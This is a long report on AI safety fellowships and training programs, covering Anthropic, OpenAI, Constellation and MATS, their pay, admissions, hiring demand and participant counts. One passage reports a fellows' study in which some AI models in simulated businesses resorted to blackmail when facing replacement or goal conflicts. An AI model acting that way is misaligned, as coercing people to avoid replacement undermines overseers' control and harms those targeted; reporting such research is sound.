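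A reinforcement learning environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring a model's attempts, so that training can strengthen whatever scores well. Fellows on that track may build environments that improve Claude, Anthropic's model, in a subject they know well, or environments for tasks related to safety. Both kinds require the same skills. Systems fellows do work that is further from safety. WFH.team's *Anthropic Fellows Program, ML Systems & Reinforcement Learning*, a copy of the listing for January 2027, includes software to make an open-source project work on more kinds of chip and a simulator for the chips that run AI models. The listing also gives the smart-contract study as an example of an engineering-heavy project, so the tracks overlap.

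Anthropic does not claim that all this is safety research. In the reinforcement learning posting, it mentions "capabilities-focused projects" and says that Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the others directly. All applications went through one portal at that point, but Anthropic was planning to separate them. By the autumn, it was advertising a workspace in San Francisco for the reinforcement learning and systems fellows.

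The shared name still causes confusion because Anthropic does not specify whether its total of more than 200 fellows includes the new tracks. Anyone who counts them all as entrants to AI safety may be counting people who make models more powerful. MATS treated alumni who went into capabilities research as a downside of its program, whereas Anthropic now recruits people for such research through a program that began as a safety fellowship. Whether this is a problem depends on whether a company that takes the risks seriously does more good by building the most advanced models than harm by speeding up the competition. If it does, engineers who improve Claude may be helping indirectly with safety, but otherwise the new tracks undo some of the good that the safety track does.

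Two other fellowships explicitly aim to improve Claude. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, more than 20 scientists and engineers took part in a pilot earlier in 2026, and their datasets now inform how Anthropic trains Claude. The next group will build tests of whether Claude can plan experiments and recognise its own blind spots. A parallel group of philosophers, economists, lawyers and others will work on questions without a single checkable answer. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers them the company's latest models and internal evaluation tools. This gives them closer access to the company's systems than most safety fellows, who work mainly with open models and public APIs.

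### Constellation and the Astra Fellowship

Constellation's center in Berkeley receives more than 300 visitors a week. It houses Anthropic's safety and security fellows and provides workspace for OpenAI's. Constellation also runs the Astra Fellowship, for people who want a full-time job in AI safety or want to start an organisation. Applicants don't need experience in the field, and Constellation helps those from abroad with visas. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* describes a five-month program, but the January 2026 cohort's timetable has a main phase until the end of March and an extension until the end of June.

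One stream is for machine-learning research and the other is for strategy and governance. Constellation listed 11 mentors for the research stream. Five were from Redwood Research, two from Truthful AI, one from SecureBio and three from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three company researchers took part through their employers' own fellowships, which Constellation helps to run. Research fellows had about $15,000 a month for computing, the same as at Anthropic, and all fellows had weekly mentoring and help from Constellation's research managers.

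Thirteen of the strategy stream's 34 mentors worked at Coefficient Giving, a funder. Working with them probably gave fellows a good idea of which projects might attract a grant. It also meant that fellows' supervisors might later decide whether to fund them, much as Anthropic's mentors may later help decide whom to hire. Constellation expects many fellows to join organisations where mentors work.

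Several mentors had been through a similar program themselves. Aryan Bhatt was an Astra fellow under Buck Shlegeris at Redwood Research, then joined Redwood, where he now leads a team. Max Daniel had been a research scholar at FHI, and Thomas Larsen had been through MATS. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, at Astra. The scenario they began there became *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how AI might advance very quickly, and the three later set up the AI Futures Project.

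Constellation reports that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, at organisations such as METR, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. It doesn't give the size of the cohort or explain how it counted. Astra also selects people who already want such a job, so some of them would have found one without it. Accounts from individual fellows are better evidence, even though Constellation chose which ones to print. Michael Chen worked with METR during the program, joined its policy team immediately afterwards and believes Astra led directly to his job.

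In September, Isaac O (2026) advertised another five-month round in *Astra Fellowship 2027*. In early November, cleverhack still gave January 2026 as Astra's latest cohort and listed only an interest form for future cohorts.

### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced a safety fellowship on 6 April 2026, a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) invited applications from fields including computer science, social science and cybersecurity. Priority topics included safety evaluation, ways to oversee AI agents, and the misuse of AI in areas where it could do severe harm. Fellows receive a stipend, computing resources and a mentor from OpenAI, and can work at Constellation or remotely. By the end they must produce a substantial output, such as a paper, a dataset or a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models).

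OpenAI's fellows get API credits but no access to the company's internal systems. They can test whether a model gives dangerous advice or deceives users by sending it thousands of prompts and analysing the answers, but they cannot examine the weights or training data of OpenAI's private models. Fellows who want to study a model's internals have to use an open model, and their findings may not apply to OpenAI's private ones. Anthropic's safety fellows also work mostly with outside tools.

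The announcement drew criticism mainly because of its timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the announcement came hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The reporters wrote that OpenAI had dissolved two safety teams and no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. When they asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied that this was "not, like, a thing". Farrow also pointed out the timing on social media.

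The timing is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. The company must have been planning the fellowship before the article came out, because it had already fixed the dates and arranged workspace at Constellation. It may still have chosen that day to announce it. The history of its safety teams is more troubling. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, who complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", is now a possible mentor in Anthropic's fellowship. OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. A few outside researchers on short projects cannot replace permanent teams with access to unreleased models.

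A fellowship can still produce good research, but someone at OpenAI has to act on it. *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (Waters, 2026) noted that researchers in such programs usually have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI had not explained how their findings would affect its decisions. In April The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not answered the specific claims in *The New Yorker*, and the company does not seem to have replied to criticism of the fellowship's timing since then. OpenAI was due to notify successful applicants by 25 July but does not appear to have announced their names or number.

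### The Anthropic Residency

In autumn 2026 Anthropic revived the name of its earlier residency for a new program. It invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and very experienced engineers to spend six weeks, three months or six months on AI research, with applications due by 22 November. Participants need no background in machine learning, and the program includes time to study it. Anthropic pays them at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Possible mentors include Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor.

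Anthropic says that as AI models improve, the most valuable skill in AI research is increasingly the ability to set a research agenda and judge what is worth doing. It believes senior people in other fields often have this skill already. But residents work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, so they will have little chance to use it at first. This arrangement may suit someone who has six weeks and has never trained a neural network. People who already have a research agenda might be better off with the new MATS residency, which lasts 6 to 24 months and, according to cleverhack, lets researchers pursue their own.

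The word "safety" is ambiguous here too. The announcement addresses people who want to make AI safe and beneficial, but Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a summary of the British listing, lists machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning among the teams residents may join.

### The company's influence on research

Companies can offer newcomers resources they would struggle to get elsewhere, including expensive computing and mentors who work on the newest models. Company staff also know which safety methods are practical in a real product. The fellow's defence against jailbreaks might have remained a paper if they had worked at a university, because nobody there could have added it to Claude.

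The worry is that companies will support only research that is in their interest, or at least not against it. AI Safety Camp runs projects on stopping or pausing AI development, which a company is unlikely to pitch to its fellows. Independent researchers may also ask whether a company keeps its safety promises or should release a particular model. A company can leave such questions off its project list without forbidding them, and nobody outside will notice.

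Fellows who hope for a job also have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, just as candidates at MIRI's workshops had a reason to hide their doubts. Some published work suggests that this pressure is not overwhelming. In one Anthropic project, fellows gave 16 leading models from several companies control of email accounts in simulated businesses. Some models resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. Anthropic still advertises the fellowship with this study. However, the study shows a problem across the industry, which is easier for a company to publish than a weakness found only in its own model.

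Anthropic and OpenAI could answer part of this concern by publishing the terms on which fellows work. In their announcements, they encourage fellows to publish but do not say whether the company can delay or block a paper, or whether fellows may criticise its decisions. It would also help if they released each cohort's full list of proposed projects, including those no fellow chose.

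## How the programs became professional after 2023

Independent programs had to build the recruiting, legal and computing support that a company already has when it starts a fellowship. In 2018 five volunteers ran the first AI Safety Camp in a hostel for about €550 per participant. By 2026 the larger programs had permanent staff, several rounds of admission tests, and budgets for housing, visas and computing.

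### Research managers

As the programs became professional, they created a new kind of job, the research manager, a program employee who helps fellows plan and finish their projects while the mentor remains responsible for the research. MATS gives every fellow a research manager, as do the Astra Fellowship and Pivotal, a nine-week fellowship in London.

Three people who had managed research at MATS described the job in a recruitment post. Daniel Filan had studied for a PhD in AI under Stuart Russell, decided against a research career, and found that he still enjoyed talking about research. He spends most of his time with fellows and their mentors, helping the fellows stay productive and decide what to do next. Jeffrey Heninger, who used to work on nuclear fusion, found that some fellows want to discuss technical details, others need help with a schedule, and some mainly need a person to talk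 to when the program becomes stressful. Avery Griffin went through AI Safety Camp and then MATS before becoming a research manager at MATS.

Filan also estimated how much a research manager adds. Fellows think, on average, that research management helps them get 18 percent more done, so a manager with six fellows would add about as much as one extra fellow (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan considered this plausible but not obvious, since the fellows were guessing how they would have done without help. One former fellow put the gain at more than 100 percent. Even a smaller gain may justify hiring a manager, because an extra fellow, unlike an extra manager, needs a mentor.

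Research managers are hard to find. According to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. It adds that good managers often don't need to be great researchers, and suggests recruiting project managers and executive coaches who have some familiarity with the field. MATS has a much smaller pool to recruit from because it wants people with research experience and relevant technical knowledge. Its managers often have advanced degrees in subjects such as physics or computer science.

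The programs now have layers of management too. At MATS, a senior research manager leads three or four other research managers, who together would look after 18 to 24 fellows at Filan's ratio. MATS was also recruiting community, program and operations staff, and someone to handle computing. Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 that now runs SPAR, doubled its staff in six months and then advertised ten more roles.

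### Admissions and practical help

The first AI Safety Camp accepted 25 of its 32 applicants. Applicants to Astra now go through four selection stages, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*: an application screen, a coding test with reference checks, work tests, and an interview. Pivotal (2026) asks applicants to complete a general form and a section for each mentor they want to work with. Shortlisted applicants then do a short video interview, a task related to the mentor's research, and a personal interview.

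Successful applicants get far more practical help than they used to. About half of MATS fellows come from abroad, and MATS helps them get J-1 visas, the US visas for exchange visitors. It also pays for their housing, meals and travel. Constellation supports J-1 visas and accepts international students whose universities approve the work. ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, England, covers visas, meals, transport and research expenses, according to cleverhack.

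### Pay and computing

The main programs' terms have improved quickly but still differ widely. The weekly figures below are in dollars, with pounds converted at $1.30.

| Program and round | Length | Pay | Pay per week | Computing per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $1,250 | about $4,300 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | about $1,480 | up to $16,000 (technical) |
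| LASR Labs, summer 2026 | 13 weeks | £11,000 | about $1,100 | – |
| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks | £15,000 | about $1,500 | – |
| Pivotal, early 2026 | 9 weeks | £6,000–£8,000 | about $870–$1,160 | some support |
| Astra, from September 2026 | 5 months | $8,400 a month | about $1,940 | up to $15,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $3,850 | about $15,000 |

For the twelve weeks of summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow $15,000, plus $12,000 for computing. For winter 2027, it raised the pay by about 18 percent and more than tripled the computing budget for technical projects, although the new budget is a maximum and many fellows will spend less. Fellows on other tracks can spend up to $8,000 a month on computing. Fellows who win an extension get $7,680 a month.

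LASR Labs, which puts small teams to work on a paper in London, offered £11,000 in October 2024, according to Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*. It offered the same amount for summer 2026, after nearly two years of inflation, then raised it by 36 percent for the following winter. Competition for the same applicants probably explains part of the increases at both programs.

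The Pivotal figures come from Harvard's *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow* and the Anthropic figures from the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. Anthropic pays fellows in Britain £2,310 a week, about a fifth less than in the United States. The table understates MATS's support because MATS also provides housing, while LASR participants pay London rent out of their stipends. But free housing would not close the gap with Anthropic, whose fellows earn at a rate of about $200,000 a year.

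In 2023 MATS kept its stipends well below industry internship pay, partly to discourage people who were not interested in safety. That is harder when a company pays 2.6 times as much for similar work. Fellows may also find it hard to move on, since many of the employers they are supposed to join are nonprofits with fewer than 50 staff that cannot match technology companies' salaries.

### The ladder

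As programs multiplied, an informal order developed among them. Kairos and Constellation describe the usual path as a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then SPAR, then MATS, followed by junior and eventually senior research jobs.

The first step is usually one of BlueDot's main courses, which are free and take 25 to 40 hours. SPAR takes more time, but people can still do it alongside a job or a degree. Participants work remotely for three months, at 5 to 20 hours a week according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, or 65 to 260 hours in total. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, and SPAR looks for mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. People who have just finished one program can therefore supervise people at an earlier step, which partly explains how SPAR grew so fast. In autumn 2025 it offered more than 80 projects and expected to take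 over 200 participants. By spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects.

In autumn 2025, 13 percent of people who applied to one or two SPAR projects got a place, compared with 33 percent of those who applied to between six and ten. SPAR therefore encourages people to apply widely. The advice is sound, but extra applications help less than they would if each had an independent chance of success. A chance of about 9 percent per project would account for the 13 percent, and eight independent applications at that rate would give a 53 percent chance of at least one place. The actual figure is probably lower because mentors tend to agree about who is ready.

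The next step means leaving a job or pausing a degree. LASR participants spend the first week learning to judge which research projects are promising, then write a paper as a team. Four of the five groups in 2023 had a paper accepted at a workshop or conference, and half of the papers from spring 2025 got into NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. ERA takes people at any career stage with technical or other relevant expertise, and covers governance as well as technical work. Pivotal has about 25 fellows at a time and accepts around 3 percent of applicants. In its experience, a good match with a mentor can matter more than an applicant's general background. Some of Pivotal's 129 alumni later joined Anthropic's fellowship, and others went straight to jobs or PhDs.

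MATS, Astra and the company fellowships are the most selective programs. Astra's technical applicants need to program well in Python and know the basics of machine learning and AI safety. Some mentors also want "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Anthropic's fellowship is probably the hardest to get into. cleverhack repeats estimates that part-time remote programs accept about 20 percent of applicants and that selective full-time programs accept 3 to 10 percent.

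Nobody has to take every step, and people do not always move upwards. ARENA, for example, now takes some people who already work in the field. The order is mainly a guide for newcomers and for the staff who suggest alternatives to those they reject.

### What employers want

The entry programs have produced many junior researchers. By Kairos and Constellation's count, about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Employers say they can hire only some of them.

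In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders to update an earlier MATS report based on 31 interviews in 2024. They told him there were too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. Each can supervise only so many people well, so an organisation may have money for more staff but not enough senior researchers to supervise them. Such organisations hire only people who need very little supervision. Because a bad hire would do them serious harm, they rely above all on the word of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate. Hiring this way makes the shortage hard to escape, since people become senior researchers partly by working under one. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers prevented them from hiring.

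AI tools are making the problem worse. Interviewees found that experienced engineers get much more out of coding tools because they notice and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accept what the tool writes, and someone has to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

MATS sorts researchers into Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage projects and support other people's work. Most technical organisations still wanted Iterators, but expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. If they are right, fellowships that teach people to carry out a mentor's idea are preparing many fellows for work that AI will soon do. MATS had not systematically checked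 how well the predictions in the 2024 report had held up, but thought the three types were still useful and that the emphasis had shifted.

BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar result from talks with more than ten hiring managers. The managers most wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. Few people have worked in AI safety for five years, so employers would accept a strong record from another field. BlueDot concluded that capable outsiders lacked mainly knowledge of the field, and recommended its own course.

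Training people is the main work of both MATS and BlueDot, and each found a need for something it could provide. Still, other evidence supports their findings. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026), only about four of the 69 jobs being advertised by eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026 (6 percent) were open to people early in their careers. Another 46 percent had explicitly senior titles. The count leaves out the large AI companies and any job that an employer fills without advertising it.

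Experience requirements are less strict outside technical research. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025), a survey of leaders of safety organisations, found that one to three years of relevant work and a BlueDot course or fellowship could be enough. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI.

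### The shortage of generalists

Kairos and Constellation use the word "generalists" for the program managers, recruiters, grantmakers, founders and chiefs of staff who keep organisations running. By their count, only about seven fellowships train generalists, with around 300 places in 2026. In their experience, a research vacancy attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a non-research vacancy may attract hundreds of applications, of which none to five meet the basic requirements.

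Kairos and Constellation accept that those hundreds include plenty of good administrators for finance, law and human resources, where an experienced professional can do the job without knowing much about AI safety. But they think that someone who runs a fellowship, for example, has to understand the field well enough to recognise a good opportunity. They also concluded that research fellowships rarely supply generalists, because the programs are much better at steering undecided people into research.

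*Scaling organisations making AI go well* claims that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more. Most of its evidence is anecdotal, drawn from two years of running programs and conversations with about 30 leaders, and the same post announced a program for generalists. It also cites two surveys, which may include Conor Barnes's, in which organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations roles.

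### Two residencies

The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation announced, brought 27 generalists to Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. They spent the first few weeks developing proposals and meeting people in the field, then carried out a project with a budget and an experienced adviser. Some could continue for another three months.

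Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes the residents' projects. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers typically get no training, and began a series of workshops for them. Matt Handzel worked as chief of staff for a new organisation, mostly on recruiting. Vy Tran looked into placing experienced organisers full-time with university groups. Many of the other projects also aimed to bring people into the field, including a weekend for 40 champion debaters. So the residency has added to the staff who run entry programs, but it does little directly to ease the shortage of research mentors. The residency's organisers hope that most residents who want a job will have one within a year, so the results will not be clear until summer 2027.

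The MATS Residency is for experienced researchers. MATS (2026) plans to take up to 30 a year, for 6 to 24 months each. It will pay them $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus up to $25,000 for relocation, and will set no fixed limit on computing. Even the lowest salary is more than three times what a senior scholar earned on FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which also let people choose their own research questions for up to two years. A full year's salaries for 30 residents would total $4.7 million to $8.6 million.

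MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people moving in from other fields, such as professors on sabbatical, cybersecurity specialists and lawyers. It also takes MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a leading AI company. Anchor offers independent researchers a staff position for up to two years, with a major review after 12 months. Incubation is for people founding a research agenda or an organisation. They must state at the start what would make them stop or change direction, and how they will handle findings that someone could misuse.

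Residents review their progress with MATS every 12 weeks and spend at least a third of their time in an office in London, Berkeley or Washington. Advisers give residents feedback but do not supervise them. Applications for the first intake closed on 31 October 2026, and the residencies will start in early 2027.

The residency addresses the complaint that fellowships produce too few people who can set a research agenda. The Bridge track could also bring in future mentors, since professors who change subject already know how to supervise students. But residents do not have to mentor anyone, so at first the program will use up senior people's time. MATS also has to find residents among experienced people whom other organisations are trying to hire.

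### The case against longer ladders and more tests

Both applicants and people who run programs have worried that the system shuts out good people, partly because it takes so long. Someone who took a five-week BlueDot course, ARENA, SPAR, MATS and a six-month extension would spend about 60 weeks on them, not counting the gaps between them. Applications for the January 2027 MATS cohort closed more than four months before it starts. Students can live with this uncertainty more easily than people with children or a mortgage.

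Experienced people, whom employers say they want most, may find it especially hard to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, technology and policy. They described entering the field as the most complicated career change they had made.

Applying also takes a lot of work for a small chance of a place. If Pivotal accepts 3 percent of applicants for 25 places, about 830 people apply. At an hour and a half each, they spend roughly 1,250 hours on the first stage, or 50 hours per place. With so many applicants, small errors in judgement decide who gets in. References can also favour insiders. Constellation encourages applicants to name a referee from its own network where possible, but a newcomer may not know anyone in it.

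In response, Pivotal has shortened its application form so that most people should finish the main part in under an hour, and has published a simple calculator to help people decide whether applying is worth their time. MATS does not require its residents to have formal publications or academic titles, and has told people to apply even if they are unsure whether they qualify. Stipends also help, because an unpaid program excludes anyone who cannot afford to work for nothing, however simple its form. Woodside defended the stipend for ML Safety Scholars for this reason.

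Tests can also help outsiders. An employer who relies on recommendations from trusted colleagues will overlook a good programmer in a country where nobody works in AI safety, but a coding test gives that person a chance. This is a strong argument for work tests but a weaker one for adding stages, since each extra stage gives people with little free time another reason to drop out.

Teichman's interviewees disagreed about how long an assessment should be. Some thought three months was too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others proposed four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. They also wanted mentors to rate every fellow on the same qualities, such as independence and speed, because ordinary academic references are almost always glowing.

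Bryan Sukidi, a Generator resident, has tried to reduce the repetition with Talent Commons, a shared directory to which programs contribute information about consenting applicants and participants. Kairos has been preparing a trial with MATS and Constellation. If one program had no room for a strong applicant, another could then find them without the applicant having to start again. But a poor assessment could follow someone from program to program, whereas separate applications give people several independent chances. Letting applicants see and correct their entries would reduce that risk.

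## How many people took part, 2015 to 2026

For now, any total must come from the programs' own figures, which do not all count the same thing. Some programs give the number of people they admitted, others the number who started or finished, and a few published only a planned number. Sukidi's shared directory may one day make it possible to follow people from program to program.

The first table covers programs that took up most of a participant's working day. A dash means there is no usable count, and an empty cell means no program of that kind was running. MATS's winter cohorts appear under the year they ended.

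| Year | MIRI and CFAR | MATS | Bootcamps and full-time courses | Other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | | | |
| 2016 | 14, plus about 23 at CFAR for ML | | | |
| 2017 | – | | | – |
| 2018 | 20–24 planned, plus about 120 at AIRCS | | | 9 FHI scholars |
| 2019 | 31, plus about 135 at AIRCS | | | – |
| 2020 | – | | | 27 FHI summer fellows |
| 2021 | | – | | – |
| 2022 | | 31 | 28 at the first MLAB, 63 ML Safety Scholars graduates | – |
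| 2023 | | 118 | at least 16 at ARENA | – |
| 2024 | | about 153 | 33 at ARENA in autumn | 15 Pivotal fellows |
| 2025 | | about 178 | – | 38 Pivotal fellows |
| 2026 | | 120 in summer | 26 at ARENA in spring | 27 Generator residents |

The earliest firm count is the 14 people at MIRI's 2016 summer program. The AIRCS figures are the number of workshops multiplied by a typical attendance of 15, so they count people who came back more than once. CHAI's interns are left out because the nine it named cover two years combined, and Anthropic's fellows are left out because the company gives only one total for everyone since 2025.

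### Person-weeks

According to the table, MIRI and CFAR filled about 166 places in 2019, almost as many as the roughly 178 that MATS filled in 2025. But most of the 2019 places were in four-day programs, so person-weeks (the number of participants multiplied by the length of the program in weeks) give a fairer comparison.

Nine AIRCS workshops a year, each with 15 people for four days, come to 540 person-days, or about 77 person-weeks. MATS planned for 120 fellows over 12 weeks in summer 2026, or 1,440 person-weeks, nearly 19 times as many. The 2016 MIRI program came to 32 person-weeks. In 2019, the summer program and the AIRCS workshops together came to about 139 person-weeks, compared with about 1,780 for the two MATS cohorts of 2025.

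MATS expected about 75 percent of its summer 2026 fellows to continue into an extension of at least six months. That would be 90 people for 26 weeks, or 2,340 person-weeks, considerably more than the main program.

Person-weeks measure the time people spent, not what they got out of it. CFAR counted eight AIRCS alumni in new safety jobs after about 200 places, or roughly 114 person-weeks, which is one new job for every 14 person-weeks. If 80 percent of MATS alumni work in the field, as MATS claims, a ten-week program produces one such person for every 12.5 person-weeks, not counting any extension. The two figures are surprisingly close for such different programs. However, neither is adjusted for what people would have done anyway, and AIRCS invited many experienced programmers who could start a job without much more training.

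### Reading courses and part-time programs

Reading courses have far more participants than any full-time program, so a combined total would mostly reflect the reading courses. The second table therefore lists reading courses, full-time programs, and part-time research programs separately.

| Year | Reading courses | Part-time research programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | 21 at the first AI Safety Camp |
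| 2021 | 178 on AGI Safety Fundamentals, including the pilot | – |
| 2022 | 342 offered places on the alignment course | – |
| 2023 | 900 on all BlueDot courses | – |
| 2024 | 3,500 on all BlueDot courses | 130 at AI Safety Camp |
| 2025 | – | about 300 at SPAR in autumn |
| 2026 | – | – |

SPAR had expected just over 200 people in autumn 2025. The BlueDot figures may be running totals rather than yearly ones.

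The summer 2021 round of AGI Safety Fundamentals, one of the largest courses of its day, had 168 participants, six times as many as the first MLAB bootcamp. But each participant had only about 24.5 hours of reading and discussion over seven weeks. That makes about 4,100 hours in total, or 103 forty-hour weeks. MLAB's 28 participants spent 84 weeks between them and worked long days, so the course took up only slightly more participant time than the bootcamp.

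### MATS cohort by cohort

MATS has published more figures than any other program, so it gives the best view of how a fellowship grew.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Completed applications | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | – | 33% |
| Winter 2022–23 | 58 | 17 | – | – |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 461 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20–23 | 429 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 1,184 | 8% |
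| Winter 2024–25 | 80 expected | – | 878 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1,454 | 7% |
| Winter 2026 | – | – | 1,296 | – |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 2,203 | 6% |

The first two rows come from MATS's *Summer 2022* and *Winter 2023*, and the summer 2025 numbers come from its *Summer 2025*. From summer 2024 to summer 2025, the share admitted is the number of fellows divided by the number of completed applications, and for summer 2026 it is the share who received an offer. The summer 2023 figure refers to the 69 people MATS accepted for online training, nine of whom did not go on to the research phase. The mentor count for winter 2023–24 is uncertain because *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* gives both 20 and 23.

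The number of MATS fellows roughly quadrupled between summer 2022 and summer 2026, while the number of mentors grew from 7 to 100. The number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to 1.2, so MATS grew by finding new mentors, not by giving each one more people to supervise. This does not mean that each fellow gets four times as much attention, because some mentors now share a project.

MATS used to describe mentors' time as its scarcest resource, but in recent years more mentors have applied than it could use. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 scholars, almost three times the number of places. MATS accepted 57 of 115 mentor applicants for summer 2025 and 27 percent of applicants for winter 2026. Some of those it rejected were probably not good enough, but money also limited the size of the cohorts.

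Funding limited numbers most clearly in the winter of 2023–24, when MATS could not admit as many scholars as its chosen mentors wanted. In a survey, many alumni had said they would have taken part for less than the $40 an hour paid in summer 2023, and 35 percent would have done so for nothing. MATS cut the stipend to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more scholars, more than a quarter of the cohort. The survey left out people who had stayed away because of the pay, and the alumni already knew what the program had done for them. MATS heard of one person who did not apply because of the pay.

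MATS reported a total of 446 fellows in December 2025, but the seven cohorts in the table from summer 2022 to summer 2025 add up to about 480, even without the first trial. The most likely explanation is that some people took part twice and MATS counted them once, although two of the cohort sizes are also approximate.

By August 2026 the total had passed 630, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. If 120 of the additional 184 or so were in the summer cohort, the winter 2026 cohort had only about 64. That would be the smallest cohort in two years, which seems unlikely given the number of applicants. The published total may have been out of date, or MATS may have changed what it counts.

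### More applicants for each place

MATS admitted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. The actual drop was smaller, because the 2025 figure counts everyone who submitted the first stage of the application. About 7 percent of those who completed every stage got in. The 2025 rates imply that nearly 2,300 people submitted the first stage and more than a third of them did not finish.

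Places at MATS became much harder to get, even by a consistent measure. Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, applications rose almost fivefold while the number of fellows doubled. This comparison uses only summer cohorts because winter cohorts attract fewer people. Applications fell by a quarter between summer 2024 and the following winter, then reached a new high in summer 2025, according to MATS's unsigned analysis, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026).

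MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) gives exact numbers for each stage of selection in summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screening and 804 then applied to streams. Streams ranked 189 of them as candidates they would accept, and 126 received offers. The same analysis also gives a figure of about 600 people reaching the streams, but that probably covers only the empirical track, where the number was 638.

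The odds also depended on the applicant's interests. About 6.4 percent of people who selected the empirical track received an offer, compared with 2.2 percent of those who selected computing infrastructure. People could select several tracks, and their offer may have come from another one, so these are not the tracks' acceptance rates. In summer 2023, individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 0 to 31 percent, and one mentor found nobody suitable.

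It is harder to say who the additional applicants are. The applicant analysis concludes that people with only a bachelor's degree make up a growing share, but its figures show that share falling from 44 percent in summer 2024 to 35 percent in summer 2026. The share with doctorates rose from 20 to 28 percent by winter 2026, then apparently dropped to 8 percent in summer 2026. However, the percentages for that summer add up to only 75, so the breakdown omits a quarter of applicants, many of whom may have doctorates.

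Applicants can also appear more than once. Seven people had two records in the summer 2026 data, which is why one part of the analysis gives 2,210 applications and another 2,203. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the applicants, or 26 percent, had applied to an earlier cohort. Adding up applications across cohorts therefore overstates how many people have applied. Reapplying also raises a person's chance of ever getting a place above the rate for one cohort. If someone had an independent 6 percent chance each time, applying twice would give them a nearly 12 percent chance of getting in.

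A low acceptance rate does not prove that the people admitted are better. MATS has cited higher coding test scores, better mentor ratings and more successful job placements as evidence that its fellows have improved. A critic from Lightcone Infrastructure argued that the typical fellow had become weaker and that many knew little about why AI might be dangerous. On this view, a prestigious program attracts more people who want a well-paid AI job, so the acceptance rate falls even as the pool gets worse. Mentors' ratings could still rise, because more mentors now look mainly for programming and machine-learning ability.

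MATS replied that most mentors valued research ability more than knowledge of strategy, and that it considered this a good thing. MATS's figures are good evidence that its fellows have become better at machine learning, but they provide little evidence about the fellows' motivation or understanding of the risks, which were the critic's concerns.

Other programs have also expanded to meet demand. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. One view is that acceptance rates across the field have stayed roughly constant since 2024 because capacity has kept up, and MATS's rates since then, between 6 and 9 percent, fit this fairly well. The steep fall in acceptance rates happened between 2022 and 2024. Several fellowships also seem to admit fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that they would rather leave places empty than lower their standards.

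### The estimate for 2026

Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. This is a forecast, as the estimate was circulating by late April, before many of the year's programs had begun. Its meaning depends on which programs count as fellowships.

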